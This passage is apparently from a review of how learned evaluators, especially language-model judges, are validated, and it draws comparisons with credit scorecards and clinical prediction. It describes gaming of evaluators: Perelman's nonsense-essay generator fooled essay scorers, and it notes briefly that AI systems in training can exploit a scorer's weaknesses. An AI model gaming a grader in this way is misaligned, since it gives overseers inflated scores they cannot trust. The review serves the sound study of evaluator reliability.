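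The subjective row matters most for learned evaluators, but it has the least evidence. Its four tasks compare physicians with a single colleague's judgment, general practitioners with a guideline expert, an admissions committee with later faculty ratings, and students with a hypothetical "judge" in a puzzle about drawing chips from bags. The puzzle shows the largest gain. The intervals overlap too much to establish that models of judges do worse on subjective criteria, but the figures also don't support the hope that a model of the judge will beat the judge when the criterion is someone else's opinion. Most of the evidence that these models perform well comes from tasks with an objective answer.

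### When agreement is the only check

Developers of automated essay scoring have long compared the machine's marks with an examiner's and asked whether the two agree about as well as two examiners do. Most tests of language-model judges follow the same plan. In these tests, the human raters are part of the comparison and also supply the answer key. The clinicians in Grove's studies could turn out to be wrong, but a language-model judge that corrects a mistake shared by all the raters loses a point.

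Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who agree on 85% of yes-or-no items, when chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.70.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports kappa for both AI judges and human raters in two cases. On PandaLM, a set of paired responses to everyday instructions, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753, well below the 0.920 that people reached with each other. On a sample of 200 answers to technical questions, which raters had graded on three levels, the best judge had a higher kappa than the human raters, 0.620 against 0.562.

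The judge could produce that second result without being a better grader than people are. An evaluator with less random error than a single rater can match the group better than one of its members does, even if it has also learned the group's shared mistakes. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite work by Elangovan and colleagues showing that the correlation between judges and people can look artificially high when the human labels are very uncertain. Low agreement among the human raters is therefore a reason to check the labels before concluding that the judge is good.

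### Items with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes raters disagree because the item itself is ambiguous. The usual practice is to collect several ratings per item and reduce them to one "gold label", typically the majority choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explain how this can lead developers to choose the wrong judge.

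Suppose 100 raters read a sarcastic comment and must label it toxic or not toxic. Thirty of them think only "toxic" fits, 20 think only "not toxic" fits, and 50 think either label is reasonable. When forced to choose, 80% of those 50 pick "not toxic". Then

share who choose "toxic" = 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.40

and the gold label is "not toxic". Yet 80 of the 100 raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. If a website wants to hide comments that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic, a judge that answers "toxic" is correct, and the standard test marks it wrong.

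Forced choices alone don't reveal the raters' views. If 40 of 100 raters label a comment toxic, those 40 may be certain that it is and the other 60 certain that it is not, or many of the 100 may have been unsure and had to pick a label. People and AI judges may also resolve the same doubt differently. Two raters who would both accept either label can choose different ones, and the test then counts them as disagreeing even though their views are the same.

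Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human ratings. The judge that standard validation selected performed 34% worse than the one they selected by taking ambiguity into account. As part of their remedy, they suggest that developers ask raters to tick every label they consider reasonable, or add a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use. The judge is still compared with people's opinions, but those opinions are recorded more accurately.

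### Replacing the judge

A bank considering a new scorecard can run the old and new versions on past accounts and see which one better predicts the defaults. A developer who upgrades a judge model can compare it only with human labels, and often applies it to responses that have none. If a chatbot's average score then rises, the new judge may be more accurate, or it may have a different bias.

Yang and colleagues tested whether upgrading a judge makes it more accurate, using four sets of human-labeled responses. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and four successive releases of a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Only the first step up in size, from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, brought a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and only on two of the four sets. On LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading responses, accuracy rose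 from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 judge did no better than the smallest (76.9% and 77.9%), and no judge was the most accurate on all four sets. These are mostly small or mid-sized models, and a stronger judge might behave differently. Still, the results give reason not to assume that a newer judge measures the same thing more accurately.

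Averaging helped Goldberg's clinicians, but combining votes from AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If a judge is right 68% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes will be right 81% of the time. Yang and colleagues found no gain close to this when they sampled the same judge repeatedly. The errors of the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes mostly repeated the first. Mixing models from different companies also produced a smaller gain than independent errors would have.

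Debates between judges changed the scores more. When Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1, a stronger model, their final accuracy on LLMBar was 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scores 90.0% there alone, so the debate may have only reproduced the stronger model's verdicts. Yang and colleagues are also cautious about the debate results because their software substituted a default verdict when it could not parse a model's answer and did not record how often this happened.

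### Reliability statistics without labels

Developers who lack labels might turn to the reliability statistics of educational testing, some of which need only one round of scoring. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of them. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions and chose which of ten checklist points to include in each, so the correct verdict on every point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the points.

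The best known of the three statistics, KR-20, indicates how well the items on a test hang together. If K is the number of items and r the average correlation between them, its standardized form is

reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.098, the formula gives 0.52. It has no term for the scorer's accuracy. Zhu calculated each statistic from the judge's verdicts and again from the correct ones. The table shows the results when an answer needs five points to pass.

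| Statistic | From the judge's verdicts | From error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual accuracy of the pass decision | 0.928 | 1 |

A judge that never errs would also have scored 0.52, so that figure should not be read as the judge's reliability. On the other two statistics, the fallible judge scores better than the perfect one. When Zhu ran simulations that held the judge's error rate at its measured value and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

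The statistics work as designed, but they describe the answers and the checklist, so Zhu needed the correct verdicts to learn about the judge. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers and overlooked only 0.1% of those that were present. This is leniency that a developer could try to fix.

Running a language-model judge several times measures its consistency. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that such judges give inconsistent scores across repeated runs. Even a consistent judge can be wrong, since it can make the same mistake every time.

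### Labels that surface form can predict

A high rate of agreement would be more convincing if a judge could reach it only by understanding the responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, using public label sets that researchers use to validate judges and reward models. They trained simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. The predictors had to pick which of two responses the label set marks as better, so guessing would be right half the time.

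The predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in the four sets of comparisons. The figure was highest, at 67.4%, for MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes on which is better. It was 62.4% for both RewardBench and its successor, which are benchmarks for reward models. Surface form predicted very little in a fifth set, HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of single responses.

RewardBench tried to stop evaluators from benefiting from a preference for long answers by requiring the better response in a pair to be no longer than the worse one. This backfired, because always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did best, at 54.7%. It presents every response in three styles and compares all the combinations, so style is a much weaker guide to which response is better.

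Chen and colleagues propose to report how much room a label set leaves for a judge to prove itself:

validation power = agreement between people − agreement reached from surface form

Suppose two people agree on 80% of the comparisons in some set, and a predictor that uses only surface form, with no understanding of the content, agrees with people on 67%. A judge that agrees with people on 75% is close to the human rate, but it has covered only 8 of the 13 points between the predictor and a person.

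None of this proves that any particular judge relies on length or formatting. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, and in those cases a judge that reads carefully would agree with the length rule for good reasons. The predictors also learned patterns specific to each set. Chen and colleagues could test a predictor trained on one set against another in only two cases, and in both it did much worse than on its own set. Their result still undermines the inference from high agreement to understanding. Finding out what a judge responds to requires changing the text, which the same team also did, and the next section covers that work.

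If a lender found that one trivial fact predicted most defaults, it would have a cheaper scorecard and no reason to worry, because default is the event it cares about. A trivial predictor of labels is worrying only because the labels are supposed to stand for something else.

### Preference as the target

The remaining defence, raised earlier, is that the raters' choice may itself be the outcome of interest. If a chatbot's users like longer answers, an evaluator should learn that preference. On this view, agreement with raters is the right test, and disagreement between raters is variation in the outcome, like the luck that decides which of two similar borrowers defaults. Chen and colleagues allow for this reading, saying that the MT-Bench votes may largely reflect a preference for length and that their data can't settle the question.

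The defence seems right for some purposes. There is no hidden fact about which of two jokes is funnier or which tone is more pleasant, so the only way to test an evaluator on such questions is to check whether it predicts new votes. The votes still have to come from the people whose preferences matter, and the previous section showed how much can go wrong in combining them.

The defence doesn't cover accuracy or safety, where a rater can be mistaken. People can also change their minds once they learn more, as when someone prefers a confident answer about fixing a boiler, then follows it and finds that the boiler still leaks. Einhorn's pathologists could not have used the defence at all, because a severity rating is meant to describe the patient's disease.

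### Putting outcomes back

An evaluator that isn't meant to predict preference has to be checked against something other than preferences. Programmers can run code, and Zhu could write answers with known contents. Open-ended professional advice is harder to check, but for some of it there are records of what happened next.

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records in this way. It takes admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large research database, and cuts each record at a random point. The AI system under test receives only the part before the cut and answers a question about the patient, such as whether a drug dose needs adjusting. A second language model receives the whole record and writes the question, a reference answer supported by at least one event after the cut, and a rubric for that patient, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader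 decides which criteria the answer meets. The score follows the rubric formula given earlier, except that penalties reduce the points earned but not the total available, and the result cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. In an invented case, the rubric gives 8 points for lowering an antibiotic dose because of poor kidney function, 4 for checking the blood level the next day, and −6 for stopping the drug. An answer that suggests lowering the dose now and stopping the drug tomorrow meets the first and last criteria and scores (8 − 6) / 12, or 0.17.

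Nagar and colleagues also used this score to train a small model, which then reached 84.9% on 7,927 admissions held out from training, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5. The small model's lead came from the criteria tied to the later record, especially completeness, where it scored 81% to GPT-5's 60%. Its answers were also nearly three times as long. Nagar and colleagues interpret the length as thoroughness, and they may be right, but training on a rubric that rewards every relevant step also encourages long lists of steps.

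This improves on asking a judge which answer sounds better, because the rubric depends on events that the tested system had no access to, and the grader has evidence that an ordinary rater would lack. But most of those events are the doctors' own actions. If the doctors lowered the dose, an answer earns credit for lowering the dose, whether or not that helped the patient. Nagar and colleagues also excluded every admission followed by death or readmission within two years, on the grounds that the remaining records show successful care. That makes the doctors' decisions a safer guide, but it also removes the cases most likely to show that a decision was wrong. A lender who did the same would discard the defaulted loans and then score new applicants by what the loan officers had decided about the rest.

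Even with the bad outcomes included, the record shows only what followed the treatment the doctors chose. If the AI system recommends a different one, nobody knows how the patient would have fared. Lenders similarly don't know whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. Predictions avoid this problem. A system could estimate each patient's chance of returning to hospital within a month under the care actually given, and researchers could check the estimates against actual readmissions, as a bank checks its estimates against defaults, without a rubric or grader. They would need the admissions that Nagar and colleagues left out.

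## Experiments that change the text being scored

Paul Meehl devised an example to show how a person can beat a formula. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema each week, and one week he breaks his leg. The formula has no field for broken legs, so it still predicts a visit, while anyone who sees the plaster cast would expect him to stay home. Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed out in 1989 that adding a field for broken legs would not help much, because no list could cover everything that might keep someone at home. They also warned that experts who can overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions, so they spoil more predictions than they improve.

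A scorecard also ignores everything outside its listed fields. Ana, whose 105 points earned her a loan in the earlier example, would still have 105 points if a letter with her application mentioned that she had lost her job that morning, or if the letter were unusually charming. The score therefore omits any relevant fact that isn't listed, but unlisted details can't distort it either.

A learned evaluator would read the letter. A language model has learned from general text what losing a job implies, so nobody has to foresee the case and add a field for it. In this respect learned evaluators may do better than the actuarial precedent suggests. However, the letter's charm can now affect the score too. Researchers can't look up the effect of a change in a table, as anyone can with a scorecard, so they have to change the text and score it again.

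### Nonsense essays

Classical essay scorers fall between the two, because they accept open text but count only the features that someone programmed. In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates wrote a program that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. A typical sentence is "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that the program took four weeks of weekly meetings to write and that its essays got high marks from all four scoring engines the team could access.

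One of these was e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses to help mark the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The team paid to submit essays to a GRE practice site. Of the 38 that received a mark, 16 got the top mark of 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4, according to the list in Perelman's *BABEL Generator*. The four that got a 4 were the shortest. The site also returned comments, which praised some of the nonsense essays for "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

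ETS then ran the experiment on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), which used Perelman's program to generate 106,239 essays on 100 real test questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none set off its existing warnings for suspicious essays. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, gave somewhat lower marks, but they were still much higher than the essays deserved. The marks did not change at all on one of the five writing tasks.

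The team trained a separate classifier to tell the nonsense from essays that students had written in good faith. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays, using the same features that had led e-rater to give the nonsense high marks. The vocabulary of the generated essays was so unusual that it did not overlap with that of the students' essays. But e-rater adds up weighted features, so it kept raising the score as a rewarded feature became more extreme. Lenders' scorecards limit this problem by sorting values into bands, so that an extreme value gets no more points than the top band allows.

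Cahill and colleagues also ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90 of them (the abstract gives 76, the count for just one of the five tasks). Human graders had given all but one of the 90 the lowest mark or refused to score them. In high-stakes tests, a flagged essay goes to a person, and so does any essay that e-rater and the human grader score very differently. A candidate who submitted such nonsense would therefore probably have been caught even before the new screening. ETS now holds a patent on the method, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023).

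Perelman calls the screen a solution to a problem that does not exist, because no student can run the program in an exam room. The program was meant to show that meaning has no effect on the mark, and screening for its output does not change the marking formula. He expects the screen to miss students who have learned to write in an inflated style. Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They write that developers commonly block ways of gaming the scorer as people find them, and they call for features that capture more of what good writing is. The screen in effect adds a field to the list to block one trick, and the next trick will require another field.

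Later scorers had similar problems. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) found that they could change as much as a quarter of an essay to unrelated content without lowering its score. In *AI-generated Essays*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) found limitations in e-rater when it marks essays that a language model wrote or heavily influenced.

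### Scorers built on language models

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a newer kind of scorer built by their own company. Students read about a workplace or classroom conflict and write a few sentences on how they would handle it. Language models check the answer for signs of skills such as collaboration, and a regression turns these into a mark from 1 to 5. Spelling and style are not supposed to affect the mark. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers in various ways and rescored them.

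| Change to the answer | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Added sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Added summary of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Added stock phrase of the kind candidates memorize | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of the characters | 2.98 |
| Random errors in 40% of the characters | 2.24 |

Padding barely changed the average score, and spelling errors had little effect until the text was close to unreadable. Repeating an answer lowered its score, though it had raised an earlier neural scorer's marks by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The system also gave much lower marks to good answers that Walsh and Ivan had paired with the wrong question. This is about as close as these experiments come to a broken-leg case, because such an answer looks right except that it has nothing to do with the question.

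These results are encouraging, with some reservations. An average can stay the same while individual marks go up and down. Part of the system's robustness also comes from its design, because the developers chose which skills to look for and an explicit regression combines the results. The system is closer to a scorecard that a language model fills in than to a model that reads an answer and gives a mark. The lower mark for repetition is also hard to interpret, because repeating an answer makes it worse to read but doesn't change how much collaboration it shows. By Walsh and Ivan's own standard, the mark should have stayed the same.

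*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that when a judge marks several aspects of an essay in one request, its general impression of the essay affects all the marks, so the criteria do not work as separate fields. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It is as if Ana's points for missed payments went up because she had lived at her address for a long time. Marking each aspect in a separate request halved the effect. Human examiners show it too, and it is unclear from the study whether the effect is stronger in AI judges.

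The same study found that two models whose marks correlated equally well with human marks could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Correlation does not measure whether one marker is consistently harsher than another. Developers can remove most of the correctable error by adjusting a model's marks using 30 to 100 human-marked essays.

### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

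Most robustness tests make a change that should not affect the score and check that the score stays the same. A judge that gave every text the same score would pass all of these tests. As the title of *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) suggests, a scorer can respond too little to changes in a text as well as too much.

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, whose work on surface form came up in the previous section, tested whether AI judges respond to changes in meaning and ignore changes in surface form. The judges had to assess whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose, as an invented example, that the evidence supports exactly the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults under 40". Changing "adults under 40" to "adults" makes the claim cover more people, which the researchers call a scope edit. Deleting "may" makes the claim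 more certain without changing whom it covers, which they call a strength edit. Either edit should change the verdict, but putting the sentence in bold should not.

The team used four kinds of scope edit, three kinds of strength edit, and five kinds of control edit meant to change only the form. One language model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that the facts had stayed the same and that only the intended feature had changed. Neither model decided whether the verdict should change. If one model had set the right answers for another, the test would have missed any blind spot the two share.

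Three paid annotators made that decision instead. They saw the two sentences of each pair in random order with the evidence, without knowing which was the original, and said which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of the 478 pairs. The researchers had decided beforehand to drop any type of edit with less than 75% agreement, and they kept a pair only if the majority confirmed the intended effect. That left 246 of the 288 pairs that should change the verdict and 96 of the 190 controls.

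Many of the lost controls came from the two kinds of edit that made a sentence longer. Some early edits added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something. After the team filtered these out, one annotator still held that describing a thing more precisely changes what the sentence claims, while the other two almost never did. The researchers dropped both kinds of edit, so the remaining controls test formatting, formality and word order, but not length, which is one of the best-known sources of bias in AI judges.

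The seven judges came from seven companies and were mostly small or inexpensive models. Chen and colleagues count four domains without naming them all, and the edits they describe are all to scientific sentences. Each judge graded every sentence on a scale, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off. They then calculated two figures:

invariance = share of control edits after which the verdict stays the same

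sensitivity = share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Moving the cut-off usually raises one figure and lowers the other, so the researchers compared the judges at cut-offs where each had an invariance of at least 0.90. Invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity 0.319, meaning the judges rarely changed their verdicts when they shouldn't have, but failed to change them about two times out of three when they should have. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time.

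A judge can also lower its grade for an exaggerated sentence, but not by enough to cross the cut-off, and this test counts that as a miss. The sensitivity figure is therefore a lower bound on what the judges detect. However, a developer who uses only pass-or-fail verdicts won't see a change in grade that leaves the verdict the same.

### Why one number is not enough

Chen and colleagues report invariance and sensitivity together because a judge can easily score high on either one alone. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores the reverse. Averaging the two figures gives both of these useless judges 0.5. Taking the lower figure is no better, because a judge that tosses a coin for every verdict scores 0.5 on both and would beat every real judge in the test except Claude Haiku 4.5.

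Their further claim, that no single score can separate a valid judge from a broken one, is too strong. If we add the two figures and subtract 1, all three useless judges get 0, a perfect judge gets 1 and the real ones average 0.26. But this index treats a missed exaggeration and a false alarm as equally bad. A medical journal's editor might worry more about missed exaggerations, and a developer who needs stable rankings might worry more about false alarms. Both need the two separate figures to choose a judge.

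Comparing judges on sensitivity alone can also favor the worse one. Suppose judge B's invariance is 0.05 higher than judge A's at any given sensitivity, so B is always the better choice. If A's usual cut-off gives it a sensitivity of 0.9 and B's gives it 0.1, the comparison will strongly favor A.

### More cases and more certainty

The judges missed exaggerations of strength more often than exaggerations of scope. On average, they changed their verdicts after 26% of strength edits and 38% of scope edits. The table shows the average for each kind of edit.

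| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighboring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Single observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Conditions deleted | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge deleted | Strength | 21.0% |
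| Clauses reordered | Control | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | Control | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Control | 2.9% |

The gap was 12 percentage points. The researchers had predicted 33 and had promised to call their hypothesis refuted if the gap was below 10. All seven judges showed the gap, though it was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. The model that checked the edits, which was not one of the judges, showed the same pattern, detecting that the claim had grown in 24% of scope edits and 9% of strength edits.

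Length does not seem to explain the difference. The judges gave slightly better grades to longer sentences, and scope edits tended to lengthen sentences, so this bias should have made scope edits harder to catch. The dividing line between the two groups is less certain. They overlap in the table, and the researchers found afterwards that grouping the edits by the kind of word they change fits the results somewhat better.

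Chen and colleagues also say in the abstract that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways. They acknowledge later in the paper that they had not yet run that experiment, so this is only a prediction.

Omitting "may" can mislead a reader as much as omitting "under 40". Being relatively insensitive to unjustified confidence is therefore a serious weakness in an evaluator of advice or research summaries. Raters can share this weakness, as in the earlier example of confident answers that were marked too high. But here the annotators, who compared two sentences with the evidence in front of them, identified strength edits about as reliably as scope edits.

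### Rewording the rules

A language-model judge also reads its instructions, so their wording can affect the verdict even if the text being judged stays the same. By contrast, a credit score doesn't change when a bank rewords its lending manual.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then call the agent's behavior safe or unsafe. They rewrote the policy in three ways that should make no difference: restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms, and moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, such as which cases the policy covers and how much risk it tolerates. The researchers used a rewrite only if all three annotators agreed that none of these points had changed.

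Judges sometimes change their verdicts when they simply run again, so the researchers subtracted this noise:

excess changes = changes after an equivalent rewrite − changes after rerunning the same policy

In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, which should change some verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe".

| Judge | Changes on rerunning | Excess changes after equivalent rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
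|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, so the judges clearly respond to the policy's content. Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". The worst result for a single kind of equivalent rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash on restructured sentences, while the lenient policy changed 35% of that model's verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no excess changes.

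A few percent of the smaller judges' verdicts still depend on how the policy happens to be phrased, and the effect remained when the researchers looked only at clear-cut cases. Moving the exceptions caused the most trouble for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In one case, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request, and a judge called this unsafe every time under the original policy. Moving the exceptions to the front changed the verdict to "safe". The new verdict looks right, but the judge had no good reason to change it, since the exceptions had nothing to do with the case.

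Weng and colleagues also combine their results into one score, and this single number again leaves out important information. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.54 out of 1, below GPT-5.4 mini's 0.70. It loses points only for the share of its changed verdicts that were on clear cases with equivalent policies, which was 31%, against 18% for the smaller model. But that share does not measure how many verdicts changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than on an ordinary rerun.

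### How often the edits occur

These experiments measure how a change to the text affects verdicts, but not how often the changed feature appears in the texts an evaluator scores in use. The damage depends on both. If a feature changes 70% of verdicts on the responses that contain it but appears in only one response in a thousand, it changes 0.07% of all verdicts. A feature that changes only 5% of verdicts but appears in half of all responses changes 2.5% of the total.

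Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the sentences that passed their checks are not a sample of what judges are given in deployment. In one of the two main collections Weng and colleagues used, about 10% of the cases were ambiguous, but they raised the share to half in their sample to study such cases. Verdicts on ambiguous cases are easier to change, so the switch to a lenient policy would probably change a smaller share of verdicts in the full collection.

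On real tests, ETS's screen for nonsense flagged about one essay in 4,800, and most of those were very bad essays rather than nonsense. The most spectacular failure in this literature was therefore rare in practice, at least in the form the screen can detect. The count does not cover the milder score inflation that Perelman worries about. It would also change if writers had more to gain from exploiting the scorer's weaknesses, as coached students and AI systems in training do.

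## Studies of what a score depends on

An editing experiment can only test features that someone has thought to edit, so researchers have tried several other ways to find out what makes a learned evaluator give a high score.

### Computing the reasons for a refusal

US law requires lenders to give the main reasons when they turn someone down, and a scorecard makes this easy. The lender picks a reference value for each fact, subtracts the applicant's points from it and reports the largest shortfalls. Carla, in the earlier example, had 85 points and needed 100. The table compares her points with two possible references, the maximum for each fact and an invented average for approved applicants.

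| Fact | Carla's points | Maximum | Shortfall | Average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 35 | 60 | 25 | 58 | 23 |
| Credit in use | 5 | 45 | 40 | 27 | 22 |
| Time at address | 20 | 20 | 0 | 16 | −4 |
| New applications | 25 | 25 | 0 | 22 | −3 |

Carla's main problem is that she uses too much of her credit if the lender compares her with the maximum, but it is the missed payment, by a margin of one point, if the lender compares her with the average. Neither answer is wrong, because even with a fully explicit formula, the reason for a refusal depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

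The points also show what would change the decision. If Carla cut her credit use from 95% to 80%, she would gain 20 points and get the loan. An applicant with two missed payments and otherwise the same record has only 50 points. Cutting credit use below 50% would raise that to 90, which is still too low to get the loan. Heavy credit use is a true reason for both refusals, but reducing it would change the decision only for Carla.

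*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested this problem on 20 language models, which explained refusals under seven sets of explicit rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a home, either of which was enough for refusal. A model gave the assets as the reason. That was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. When several independent rules applied, checking whether the stated reasons were true identified the explanations that could help no better than chance. The strongest models cited enough facts to reverse the refusal in 92% to 99% of these cases. The study used eligibility rules rather than scorecards, but with either, a program can change the facts an explanation cites and check whether the decision changes.

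Fair Isaac's scoring formula is explicit but confidential, so applicants get reasons without the table of points they would need to check them. Many lenders now also use machine-learned models, in which no fact has a fixed number of points because its effect depends on the other facts. These lenders explain refusals with approximations such as SHAP, which adds the facts in different orders and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose heavy credit use alone lowers a score by 10 points, a missed payment alone by 20, and both together by 50. Credit use accounts for 10 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 20. But an applicant with both problems who fixed only the credit use would gain 30 points. Lending has therefore lost some of the transparency that makes it an attractive precedent, although these models still use a fixed list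 of facts.

### Fitting weights to a judge's verdicts

Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' ratings to see how they weighed the evidence. Cao, Liu and colleagues did something similar with 21 language-model judges in *JudgeProfile* (September 2026). They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public data sets and had every judge pick the better response in each pair. The judges also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and humor. Each judge made each comparison twice, with the order of the responses switched, which took 182.7 million requests.

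When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two responses gave better advice on home workouts. All 19 rated the second response more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful. Cao and colleagues conclude that judges mostly identify the same qualities in a response but weight them differently.

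The 85.9% figure leaves out two judges that strongly favored one position, and including them lowers it to 83.6%. It also includes a comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which removes many of the doubtful cases. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. Judges that picked different winners agreed on 64% of comparisons of factual accuracy, 66% for the correctness of the final answer and 68% for the quality of the strategy, compared with 92% for harmfulness. Disagreement about factual accuracy could explain many of the split verdicts.

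Disagreements about attributes can't explain every case where two judges choose different winners. Cao and colleagues picked out cases where two judges had at least 20 attribute comparisons in common and agreed on every one. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 26% across the whole collection. The two sets of cases aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that judges often disagree about attributes and also often choose different winners when they agree on them.

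To estimate the weights, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to each judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)))

Each d records which response the judge found to have more of an attribute, and each w is the weight of that attribute. The constant b allows for a general leaning towards one response. Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986 when the researchers fitted them separately to two halves of the data. Between judges, the weights had a mean correlation of only 0.609. One version of Google's Gemma model weighted empathy above correctness, and another weighted following instructions above correctness.

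Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these weights describe behavior, not internal computation. The formulas predict about 82% of the verdicts. An attribute can also get a large weight because it often occurs with something else that affects the judge. Because the 87 attributes overlap, a regression can distribute the weight among them in many ways.

### Changing the weights

A developer can fit the weights the same way to reference labels instead of the judge's own verdicts. The language model supplies the attribute comparisons and an explicit formula adds them up, much as on a scorecard. This raised average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The gain fell to 3.99 points without RM-Bench, where style differences made the labels unusually easy to predict.

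Cao and colleagues fitted separate weights for each data set. Even whether an attribute counts for or against a response can change between sets. For example, longer responses tended to win in one set and lose in another.

The researchers tested whether the priorities could simply be written into the prompt. For four judges, they took the six attributes with the largest weights and either named them in a rubric or refitted the weights on those six alone. The table shows percent agreement with the reference labels.

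| Judge | Unchanged | Rubric naming six attributes | Refitted weights, same six | Refitted weights, all 87 | Fine-tuned on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

The rubric helped all four judges, but it did not directly set their weights. Three judges' weights moved towards the target, while Qwen3.5-4B's moved away from it even though its agreement with the labels rose. The rubric also made all four judges' verdicts harder to predict from their original attribute comparisons. A developer who writes in a rubric that correctness counts most therefore can't assume that the judge will give it the most weight.

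### Looking inside a judge

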